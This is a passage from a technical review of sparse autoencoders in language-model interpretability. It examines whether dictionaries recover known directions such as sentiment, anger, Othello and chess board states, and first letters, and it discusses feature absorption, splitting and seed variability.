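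Sparsity had a less regular effect. In GPT-2 Small, scores first improved and then worsened as Gao and colleagues allowed more active latents per token. The decline was clear at 512 active latents, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the activations. At that level, many latents are active on a large share of tokens. A very sparse dictionary is therefore not necessarily the best place to look for a known property.

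Gao and colleagues call the metric "quite noisy" and say that it needs more and better tasks. Its assumptions about which features are natural could also make its scores misleading. If a model represents "disappointed customer" and "admiring critic" but has no general sentiment feature, a dictionary that finds those two features would get a worse score even though it correctly describes the model. Because the metric averages over 61 tasks, it gives little information about sentiment in particular.

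*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses sentiment as its example of a concept to look for with k-sparse probes. It compares more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on the probing tasks, though they were slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests an encoder that uses cosines instead of the standard dot products on eight of SAEBench's probing datasets. Unlike dot products, cosines do not grow with the length of the activation. In Qwen3 8B, this change raised the average score for the best single latent from 0.667 to about 0.81. The standard encoder did better only on the sentiment dataset, by 3.5%. The paper attributes this to the length of an activation carrying information about sentiment. That is plausible for a property that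 comes in degrees, but one exception among eight datasets is weak evidence for it.

### An anger latent in GPT-2 XL

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024), Conmy and Nanda tested a dictionary against a known steering vector for anger. Other researchers had made GPT-2 XL write angrier text by adding the activation for "Anger" minus the activation for "Calm". Conmy and Nanda encoded the activation for "Anger" with an SAE of 131,072 latents. Encoding an ordinary activation instead of the difference vector avoided the misleading decompositions that Mayne and colleagues later described.

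The most active latent made up 16% of the total activation strength. It was active on angry text and promoted angry words. Conmy and Nanda added its decoder vector to the prompt "I think you're" at a range of strengths and counted the continuations that contained words from an anger-related list. They also measured how much the vector increased the model's loss on ordinary text. The latent gave a better trade-off between angry continuations and increased loss than the original vector did, even though most of the SAE's latents were never active.

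This shows matching effects on one prompt, using a crude measure of anger. The measure was a word list, which missed continuations such as one that began "I think you're a fool". The strongest effect required more than 30 times the latent's normal strength. The word "Anger" also guided the search from the start.

The same approach worked less well for weddings. The original vector was the activation for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the activation for the same sentence with "do not". The SAE split it into many latents, including two for the word "wedding", one for "talk" and several for the spaces that padded the prompt. A vector built from hand-picked, interpretable latents steered much worse than the original. Subtracting latents that were active on the negative sentence drastically improved a reconstruction. Conmy and Nanda could not explain why these latents mattered so much,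 but a search that considered only the positive sentence would have missed them.

The dictionary was still useful for cleaning up the original wedding vector. Removing two directions for spaces improved the vector's trade-off, and the SAE did not need to reconstruct the rest accurately.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared an SAE latent with the sentiment direction found by Tigges and colleagues, although public dictionaries exist for GPT-2 Small. Sentiment, like truth, has no known counterpart to the refusal latent in Qwen.

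An automatic description that mentions sentiment is not enough to show that a latent matches the sentiment direction. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists one in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small that GPT-3.5 Turbo described as "positive and negative sentiments towards various topics or entities". If the description is correct, the latent is active on both praise and complaints, so it represents the presence of an opinion but not whether it is positive or negative. Its decoder vector could then be perpendicular to the direction that separates positive from negative.

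A fair comparison would also need more than one dictionary, because a sentiment latent missing from a small dictionary might appear in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and finds that 657 latents in the larger one have no close match in the smaller.

### Why a signed property takes two latents

Sentiment has two ends, whereas the strength of a latent in a standard SAE can't be negative. Suppose a token's sentiment is $s$, positive for praise and negative for complaints, and the model stores it along a unit vector $d$. A latent with decoder vector $d$ can rebuild only the positive half. The other half needs a latent with the opposite decoder vector:

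$$s\,d = \max(s,0)\,d + \max(-s,0)\,(-d).$$

An SAE could represent both positive and negative sentiment with one latent, but the sparsity rules discourage this. If $s$ is always 1, 0 or −1, the SAE could include $-d$ in the constant that it adds to every reconstruction and give the latent a strength of $s+1$. If 5% of tokens are positive, 5% are negative and the rest are neutral, this latent would be active on 95% of tokens, with an average strength of 1.0. A pair of latents, one for each sign, would be active on only 10%, with an average of 0.1. Tigges and colleagues found that neutral words do fill the middle of the sentiment direction, so the pair should also be sparser on real text. The sentiment neuron could represent both signs by itself because its value could be anywhere between −1 and +1.

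A one-latent probe can hide this split. If every review in a dataset is clearly positive or clearly negative, a latent for praise classifies them all correctly, because it is active on the positive reviews and inactive on the negative ones. It would not distinguish a complaint from a neutral sentence, since it is inactive on both. Setting this latent to zero does nothing to a negative review, where it is already zero, while removing the direction found by Tigges and colleagues affects both positive and negative reviews.

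The latents for positive and negative words need not be exact opposites. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If $v$ is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, running from negative to positive, then positive words lie along $v+y$ and negative ones along $v-y$. When $v$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, $v+y$ and $v-y$ are also perpendicular. Each is 45 degrees from the nearer end of the sentiment axis, so even a perfect latent for positive words would have a cosine of only 0.71 with the sentiment direction. Subtracting the negative latent's decoder vector from the positive one's would recover the sentiment direction exactly.

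A search for sentiment should therefore test such differences between latents as well as single latents. Differences should have to meet a higher cosine threshold, because they can match a direction more closely by chance. Among 32,768 random vectors in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.16. Subtracting the vector closest to the opposite direction raises this to about 0.23.

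Another option is to change the SAE so that latents can take negative values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. It reports that this matches or exceeds the difference of means across seven probing and steering tasks in four models. The paper names sentiment as a signed property, but its detailed example is gender, with one latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar aim and argues that representing one coherent direction with a pair of latents splits it up and uses twice the dictionary space.

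Signed latents save space when the two ends of a property really are opposite. But if emotional words also share a strong component $v$, a signed dictionary with latents for $v$ and $y$ needs both for every such word, while an ordinary dictionary with latents for $v+y$ and $v-y$ needs only one. Tigges and colleagues point out that either pair can be derived from the other, so whether sentiment is one signed direction or two separate ones is not a well-defined question.

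## Board positions in Othello and chess models

Researchers can list every feature that a complete dictionary should contain for a board game, which they cannot do for ordinary text. An Othello board has 64 squares, each of which is empty or holds a disc of one of two colours, so there are 64 × 3 = 192 possible facts about single squares. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, which gives 768 facts about occupied squares. A short program can compute all of these after every move without human judgement. Researchers can then measure recall, the share of known features that a dictionary contains, by counting.

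The models in these experiments are small transformers trained only on lists of moves, without any direct input showing the board. The best-known one, OthelloGPT, has eight layers and activations with 512 entries, and was trained on 20 million random legal games. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far away, and predicting legal moves would be hard without keeping track of those squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) also uses a chess model of the same design. It was trained on 16 million human games, and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal.

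### From black and white to mine and theirs

Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who created OthelloGPT, first looked for the board in its activations in 2022. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20% or more of the squares wrong. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, was much more accurate. When the researchers used it to edit the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. These results suggested that the model represented the board, but not along directions in its activations.

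In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got a different result by changing the labels. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes were accurate by the fourth layer. Changing an activation along the probes' directions also changed the moves the model predicted, so the model uses these directions.

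A single occupied square shows why the labels matter. Suppose the model stores two numbers, $s$ and $m$. The value of $s$ is +1 if the disc on that square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The value of $m$ is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Disc | Turn | $s$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 |
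| White | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only $s$. A linear probe for "black" would need weights that make $w_1 s + w_2 m + b$ positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. No such weights exist, because the expression sums to $2b$ over each pair of rows, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative. The colour is the product $s \cdot m$, which a nonlinear probe can compute.

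A linear probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, so its overall accuracy overstates how well it detects colour. On a 6 × 6 board, the number of discs grows from 4 to 36 over a full game, an average of 20. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore be right on an average of 26 of the 36 squares, or 72%. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) measured 75.5% accuracy for black and white on this board size, compared with 98.0% for mine and theirs.

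A person had to think of the useful labels, because a labelled method can only find a direction for the property in its labels, and nothing in the black-and-white labels showed that the player's turn was missing. A sparse dictionary could in principle have revealed this. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually describe the board relative to the player whose turn it is, but they already expected this from the probe results.

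Later probes confirmed the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports nearly perfect accuracy in the deeper layers, and its linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the model. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports about 99.4% accuracy in each of the last three layers of OthelloGPT.

Cao and colleagues also tested a probe that builds all 192 directions out of shared parts. Each square has a vector $r_s$ and each state (empty, mine or theirs) has a vector $f_c$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

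$$r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c,$$

where $M(h)$ is a matrix computed linearly from the activation $h$. This probe has 58% as many parameters as one with a separate direction for every fact, yet its accuracy was 99.2%, only slightly lower. The directions therefore have a regular structure, with much the same "mine" component combined with different squares. An ordinary SAE learns each decoder vector separately and has no built-in way to take advantage of this.

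Accurate probes don't prove that the model follows the game consistently. In a test cited by Cao and colleagues, a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board.

### Nine of 180 features

In early 2024, researchers first counted how many of these features an SAE contains. They trained their own copy of OthelloGPT and fitted linear probes after its sixth layer. For each square, the probes gave scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three states. The researchers then scored each state against the other two, using $a - \tfrac12(b+c)$ for the first state. Of the 192 resulting scores, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start.

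The researchers trained a standard SAE with an L1 penalty and 1,024 latents on the same layer. Its encoder and decoder shared weights. About 122 latents were active at a time, which should be enough to describe 64 squares one by one. The researchers found single latents that also had an AUROC above 0.9 for only 9 of the 180 features, a recall of 5%.

All nine were for empty squares. Whether a square is empty is the easiest feature to compute, because a square stays empty until a player moves there, while a disc's colour depends on every flip since it was placed. The best latent for a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs can't be flipped. The best AUROC away from the corners was 0.83. Ten training runs with different random seeds produced features in the same places, mainly the corners and the ring of squares around the centre.

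Other researchers raised several objections in the online discussion that followed, including one about the model's quality. The model made illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT, and the probes misread 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for the best published probes. However, another team reported extremely similar results from SAEs of various sizes on the sixth layer of the original model, so poor training is unlikely to be the main explanation.

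The choice of layer mattered more. By the later layers, the model may be computing which moves are legal, which depends on combinations of squares. When the researchers trained SAEs on the third layer instead, they found latents for up to 30 features. Giving the encoder and decoder separate weights helped a little, and they revised their overall count to 33 of 180, or 18%. The counts of 9, 30 and 33 all use the same AUROC threshold but differ because they come from different layers and SAE designs. The denominator doesn't quite fit the later counts, because 180 is the number of features that probes could find in layer six.

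Probe accuracy is higher in the later layers than in the middle ones, so the amount of board information does not explain the increase. This count requires one latent to match one square, whereas a probe can combine any information in the layer. Other commenters reported the same pattern in the original model, with latents for single squares in the middle layers and for groups of squares in the later layers.

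The most fundamental objection was that single squares may be the wrong features to expect. As in the toy model of truth and length, a sparsity penalty can favour one latent for a combination over separate latents for its parts. Runs of discs of one colour are common in Othello, so one latent for a whole run can replace several for its squares. The SAE contained such latents, including one that was most active when F2 to F6 all held white discs and weakly active when E2 to E6 did.

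The AUROC threshold rejects latents of this kind even if they are never wrong. Suppose a latent is active on a share $r$ of the positions where a feature is present and on none where it is absent. A random positive example scores higher than a random negative one with probability $r$, and otherwise they tie, which counts as half. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A latent must be active on more than 80% of the positive examples to exceed an AUROC of 0.9. A latent for a run that includes F4 might be active on 30% of the positions with a white disc there. Its AUROC would be only 0.65, even though it is never active without a white disc on F4.

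The researchers replied that they accepted that people cannot choose which features a model uses. They worried that a model might represent the board both in terms that people understand and in other terms, and that an SAE might find only the second kind. A dictionary full of interpretable latents would then lack the features that people were looking for. One commenter suggested testing whether a few latents together could classify each square. Karvonen and colleagues soon ran a similar test.

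### Giving credit for combinations

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, and scored them in two ways. Both scores treat a latent as active when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The first, coverage, finds the best single latent for every board feature $g$ in a list $G$ and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_i F_1(z_i; g).$$

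The second, board reconstruction, allows partial matches. On training games, the researchers list, for each latent, every feature that is present at least 95% of the time when the latent is active. On new games, they predict that a feature is present if any latent listed for it is active, then calculate the F1 score for the whole board. So a latent for a run of five discs can count towards all five squares.

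The table gives the best score that any SAE achieved. It also includes SAEs trained on copies of the models with random weights.

| | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A dictionary can score low on coverage and high on reconstruction. Suppose ten latents are active only when a white knight is on F3, each in a different tenth of those positions. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the coverage score for this feature is 0.18. Together they identify every such knight, so the reconstruction score is 1. Coverage measures whether the dictionary has one latent per fact, as the probes have one direction per fact, while reconstruction measures whether someone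 who knows what each latent implies could read the board from the list of active ones.

The coverage score for Othello is also less impressive than it looks, because a latent that was active in every position would score about 0.4. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal the feature's frequency $p$, so its F1 would be $2p/(1+p)$. On average over a full game, about half of the squares hold discs and each player owns about half of those, so $p$ is near 0.26. The SAEs on the random model evidently had no such latent, since they scored only 0.27. In chess, a particular piece is rarely on a particular square, so a coverage of 0.48 is harder to reach by accident.

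High reconstruction scores are harder to dismiss, because predicting a board property whenever any of several latents is active increases recall but also combines their false positives. If ten latents each had the same 95 correct activations and five different false ones, each would have a precision of 95%, but the 50 false activations would reduce their combined precision to 66%. The high scores therefore suggest that the latents complement one another and do not make many separate errors.

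Most chess pieces are still on their starting squares early in the game, so a dictionary could seem to represent the board when it only represents how far the game has gone. The researchers therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from the reconstruction score. An SAE on the first layer of the chess model, where linear probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

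Karvonen and colleagues take the remaining gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that the SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations. They are probably right, but part of the gap may come from the rule for reading the board from the latents. The rule excludes a latent with a precision of 94% and ignores how far a latent's activation exceeds the threshold, whereas a linear probe can combine weak evidence from the whole activation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that another way of reading the board could give qualitatively different results.

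They also looked for features that matter for strategy and found some precise latents, including one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Reconstruction was very uneven, with an F1 score of 0.92 for whether a player could capture en passant, a special pawn move, but 0.20 for whether a pinned piece was on the board. A low score is harder to interpret here than for the board itself, because nobody has established that the model represents pins in general.

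SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual quality measures, sparsity and how well the model worked with reconstructed activations, but the larger ones did better on both board scores. Board-reconstruction F1 also varied with SAE type, ranging from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight types that Cao and colleagues compared on OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents and about 220 active at a time. A low count from one SAE is therefore weak evidence of what other dictionaries of the same model would contain.

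### Comparisons across layers

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared SAEs and linear probes in all eight layers of their own OthelloGPT. For each of ten SAE seeds, they took the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of a square and mapped the squares these latents matched. In the first layer, the latents mostly matched corners and edges, while in the second and fourth, more of them matched central squares. The maps for the probes, which counted neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a probe direction, looked more scattered.

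Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs give more distinct and robust features than probes. The maps are weak evidence for this because they measure different things. One shows the number of latents that classify a square, while the other shows the number of neurons that point in roughly the same direction as a probe. The AUROC threshold of 0.7 is also much lower than the 0.9 used in the earlier count, so the maps do not show that the SAEs recovered the board. The probes became more accurate with depth.

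Du and colleagues also used the SAEs to find latents that may represent stability, meaning that a disc can't change colour for the rest of the game. One latent in the second layer had an AUROC of 0.95 for stability in a corner, and its AUROC fell steadily from 0.91 to 0.85 for the squares along the edge from that corner. A latent that only detected a disc in the corner could produce the same pattern, because under their definition an edge disc is stable only if it is next to another stable disc. Du and colleagues suggest that the latents may represent corners and edges instead of stability. Their results also varied between two seeds.

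Cao and colleagues looked for illegal moves rather than board positions. They replaced single moves with illegal ones and calculated a score from the distance between activations at consecutive moves. The score requires a reference set of legal games, but no examples labelled as legal or illegal. Its AUROC for detecting illegal moves was 0.68 with raw activations and about 0.75 with the latents of the best of the eight SAEs. A linear probe trained with labels did better, reaching 0.94 on its own test set.

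### Starting from the latents

Zhang's thesis starts with each latent and looks for a description of it, whereas the earlier counts start with a list of board features and look for matching latents. The model plays on the 6 × 6 board, and 99.6% of its top predictions are legal moves. The SAEs use JumpReLU and have 8,192 latents, though most are never active. Zhang trained them to preserve the model's predictions, and replacing any one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hardly changed the share of legal moves.

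Zhang then fitted a decision tree to every latent with enough examples. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to predict whether the latent is active. The questions came from about 700 hand-written properties, including the contents of each square, recent moves and the directions in which discs had flipped. The share of latents with a tree whose F1 was above 0.99 fell at every layer, from 35.8% in the first to 6.8% in the last.

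Many of the simplest latents in the early layers track whether a move has been played. One is active until someone plays on square 8. Outside the four central squares, a latent like this tracks whether a square is empty, and all nine matches in the 2024 count were features of that kind. Zhang suggests that later layers check which moves are legal, a task that requires looking along several lines of discs at once and is hard to express in a short tree.

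The F1 scores may be too favourable for latents that are rarely active, because Zhang fitted the trees to balanced samples, with as many active examples as inactive ones. A tree that predicts every activation of a latent but also wrongly predicts activation in 1% of inactive positions has an F1 above 0.99 on a balanced sample. If the latent is active in only 1% of all positions, about half of the tree's positive predictions are wrong and its F1 over all positions is 0.67.

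Zhang also compared single trees with random forests of 100 trees to find out why some latents had no good description. A single tree reached an F1 of 0.9 for 70% of the SAE latents, though the thesis's layer-by-layer counts add up to only about 50% above that threshold. Neither method reached 0.9 for 20% of the latents, and Zhang concludes that the list of properties lacks the concepts needed to describe them. Even in a game with completely known rules, a researcher who can list every fact about single squares may not be able to list every concept that the latents represent.

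An intervention by Zhang supports the idea that a dictionary spreads one fact over several latents. Zhang found ten SAE latents in the fifth layer whose rules involved an opponent's disc on one square. Setting all ten to zero raised the probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc from 20.0% to 34.1%, while changing an unrelated latent gave 20.4%. The test used one position in one game, and Zhang reports smaller and larger effects for two other squares. The result shows that these latents affect the model's predictions, but a search for one latent per square would have counted at most one of the ten.

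## First letters of words: how a dictionary can miss a known direction

Board games come with a complete list of features, but the models in those experiments were trained only on moves. The first letters of words provide equally certain labels for an ordinary language model. The model receives "short" as a single token, so if it can spell the word, it must have learned that this token starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used first letters to test the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

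The researchers gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the new word's token, trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens, and tested the probes on the rest. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out. Choosing the latent with a probe limited to one latent gave similar results.

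None of the dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, matched the probes' F1 scores. The letter latents had high precision but low recall in very sparse dictionaries, and the reverse in dense ones. F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

### The latent that skips "short"

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

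Latent 1085 carried the missing information. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe direction from its decoder vector and repeated the test, the effect was no longer significant.

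A search by cosine would probably have missed this latent. Its cosine with the probe is 0.12, only slightly higher than the roughly 0.09 expected from the best of 16,000 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

### Absorption worked by hand

Let $p$ be a unit vector for "starts with S" and $c$ a perpendicular unit vector for the word "short". If we ignore everything else, the activation is $p$ on "snake" and $p+c$ on "short". The feature $c$ never occurs without $p$.

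A dictionary with separate latents for $p$ and $c$ rebuilds "short" with both at strength 1, so the L1 penalty charges for a total of 2. Another dictionary keeps the latent for $p$ but replaces the second with a merged latent, whose decoder vector is $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. It rebuilds "short" with the merged latent alone:

$$p + c = \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{p+c}{\sqrt2}.$$

The penalty is now √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every input perfectly, so the lower penalty favours the one with the merged latent. A limit on the number of active latents favours it too, because "short" now activates one latent instead of two.

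The general latent must stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. Encoder weights of $p-c$ achieve this:

$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 0.$$

In feature absorption, the latent for "starts with S" activates on "snake" and most other words that start with S, but fails to activate on words where a more specific latent already includes the "starts with S" direction.

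The SAE can also reach this solution gradually. Suppose the specific latent's decoder vector points along $c+\delta p$ and the general latent's encoder weights are $p-\delta c$. The total strength on "short" is then

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the penalty falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged decoder vector have length √2. SAEs with an L1 penalty normally keep decoder vectors at length 1. Otherwise, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* explains, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the vectors and lowering the strengths.

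Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on synthetic data with four perpendicular features. The first appeared in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. An SAE with four latents recovered all the features when they were independent, but it learned the merged solution when the second feature occurred only with the first. The first latent then failed to activate on a fifth of the inputs containing the first feature (a recall of 0.8).

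The general latent's decoder vector was still correct, so a search for the highest cosine would find a perfect match even though the latent misses one case in five. Setting the latent to zero would leave the feature in place on the inputs it misses, whereas removing the direction from the activations would remove the feature there too.

Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then stayed active when both features were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

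### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues took tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which all the latents for that letter were inactive. For each token, they found the latent with the largest effect on the model's spelling. They counted the token as a case of absorption if this latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate for a letter is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigned to that letter.

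The cosine condition is lenient, since a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would meet it about 12% of the time, so the evidence comes mainly from the effect on spelling. The measure is otherwise strict, because it does not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

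Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ReLU SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both ReLU and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They conclude that adjusting size and sparsity is not enough to fix the problem, and warn against relying on single latents to detect bias or deception. A latent for deception could look reliable on most examples but fail to activate on one kind of lie that has its own latent.

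Something similar may happen with ordinary phrases. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives before a noun and compared the latents active at the noun with and without them. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active. They report a substantial mismatch between the change in meaning that people judge and the change in the set of active latents. Absorption is only one possible cause, because an adjective also changes the model's own activation at the noun. In addition, a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so any latent that becomes active must displace another.

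### What larger dictionaries split and combine

Feature splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". The F1 score of a k-sparse probe rose clearly when it could use both. Two latents split by case are easy to find and combine, whereas absorption can scatter the exceptions across many latents, each for a single word.

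Splitting becomes more common as dictionaries grow, but larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* separates the two effects by moving latents from a larger GPT-2 Small dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction has added new information. Latents usually did so if their cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. One example responds to "make sure", and its closest counterparts had cosines of only about 0.3. Latents with a closer counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

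Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. To split these combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, "German" and words starting with a capital E. As absorption predicts, the latent for this name had taken over the direction for its first letter.

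The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing, so the parts do carry meaning. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Because it is itself an SAE, its sparsity rule could merge properties in the same way, so its parts are not necessarily basic units either.

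A larger dictionary may therefore add a missing latent for a known direction or split an existing one.

### Rare features and the London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues found a case where the dictionary was probably too small. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the dictionary with 34 million latents. They also found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it.

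By the estimate used earlier for refusal latents, a latent for a rarely mentioned borough would reduce the average squared error very little. Without that latent, the ones for London and related places may still approximate the borough, so the reconstruction need not lose all information about it.

Words starting with S are common, so rarity can't explain the gaps for first letters. Missing rare concepts and absorption also seem to need opposite remedies. A larger dictionary should have more latents for rare concepts, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries.

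Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a large enough dictionary can avoid both. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that an SAE with $m$ latents and suitable sparsity recovers any atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$th most common atom and $C$ is a constant. In other words, an atom must be common compared with the combined frequency of all those that do not fit into the dictionary. They prove a similar result for general features with more specific ones beneath them. It implies that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

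Peng and colleagues observed this for words starting with "a" in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows the recall of the best latent for "starts with a" on words with four different openings.

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

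The middle dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general latent was mostly inactive on words with those beginnings. The largest dictionary also had the specific latents, but its general latent was active alongside them.

However, the two smaller dictionaries also allowed fewer active latents per text, 32 compared with 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller ones to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from too strict a limit on active latents, which fits the finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more. Peng and colleagues did not test residual-stream activations, so their results don't show that widening the Gemma Scope dictionaries would help.

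### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Two dictionaries can differ a great deal even when they have the same size, sparsity and training text. The overlap between seeds was 30% for Llama 3 8B, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports differences between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

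Later work suggests that the latents that differ between training runs matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of the text.

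The unstable latents can still capture real structure. In synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that SAEs can recover the space spanned by a group of features while learning different individual directions within it. For example, one run might cover a plane with two perpendicular latents, and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. No latent in one run would then have a cosine above 0.71 with a latent in the other. In such a case, rebuilding a known direction from a few latents would give more consistent results across seeds than looking for one close match.

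Peng and colleagues found more agreement when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every one of five larger dictionaries. This is consistent with the 30% figure because a small dictionary should contain mainly common features, and each of its latents had up to 131,072 candidates to match. Even between dictionaries of equal size trained on different text, 26% to 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

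Saying that "the dictionary" lacks a feature is therefore a claim about one training run. If a latent has a 30% chance of appearing in any given run, it will be absent from a single run 70% of the time and from eight independent runs about 6% of the time. Similarly, a latent that closely matches the direction in one run may not appear in the next. Reporting the best cosine and the recall for several seeds would show how much a miss or a match depends on chance. This matters most for rare properties, because common ones are more likely to reappear.

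### Changes to the autoencoder

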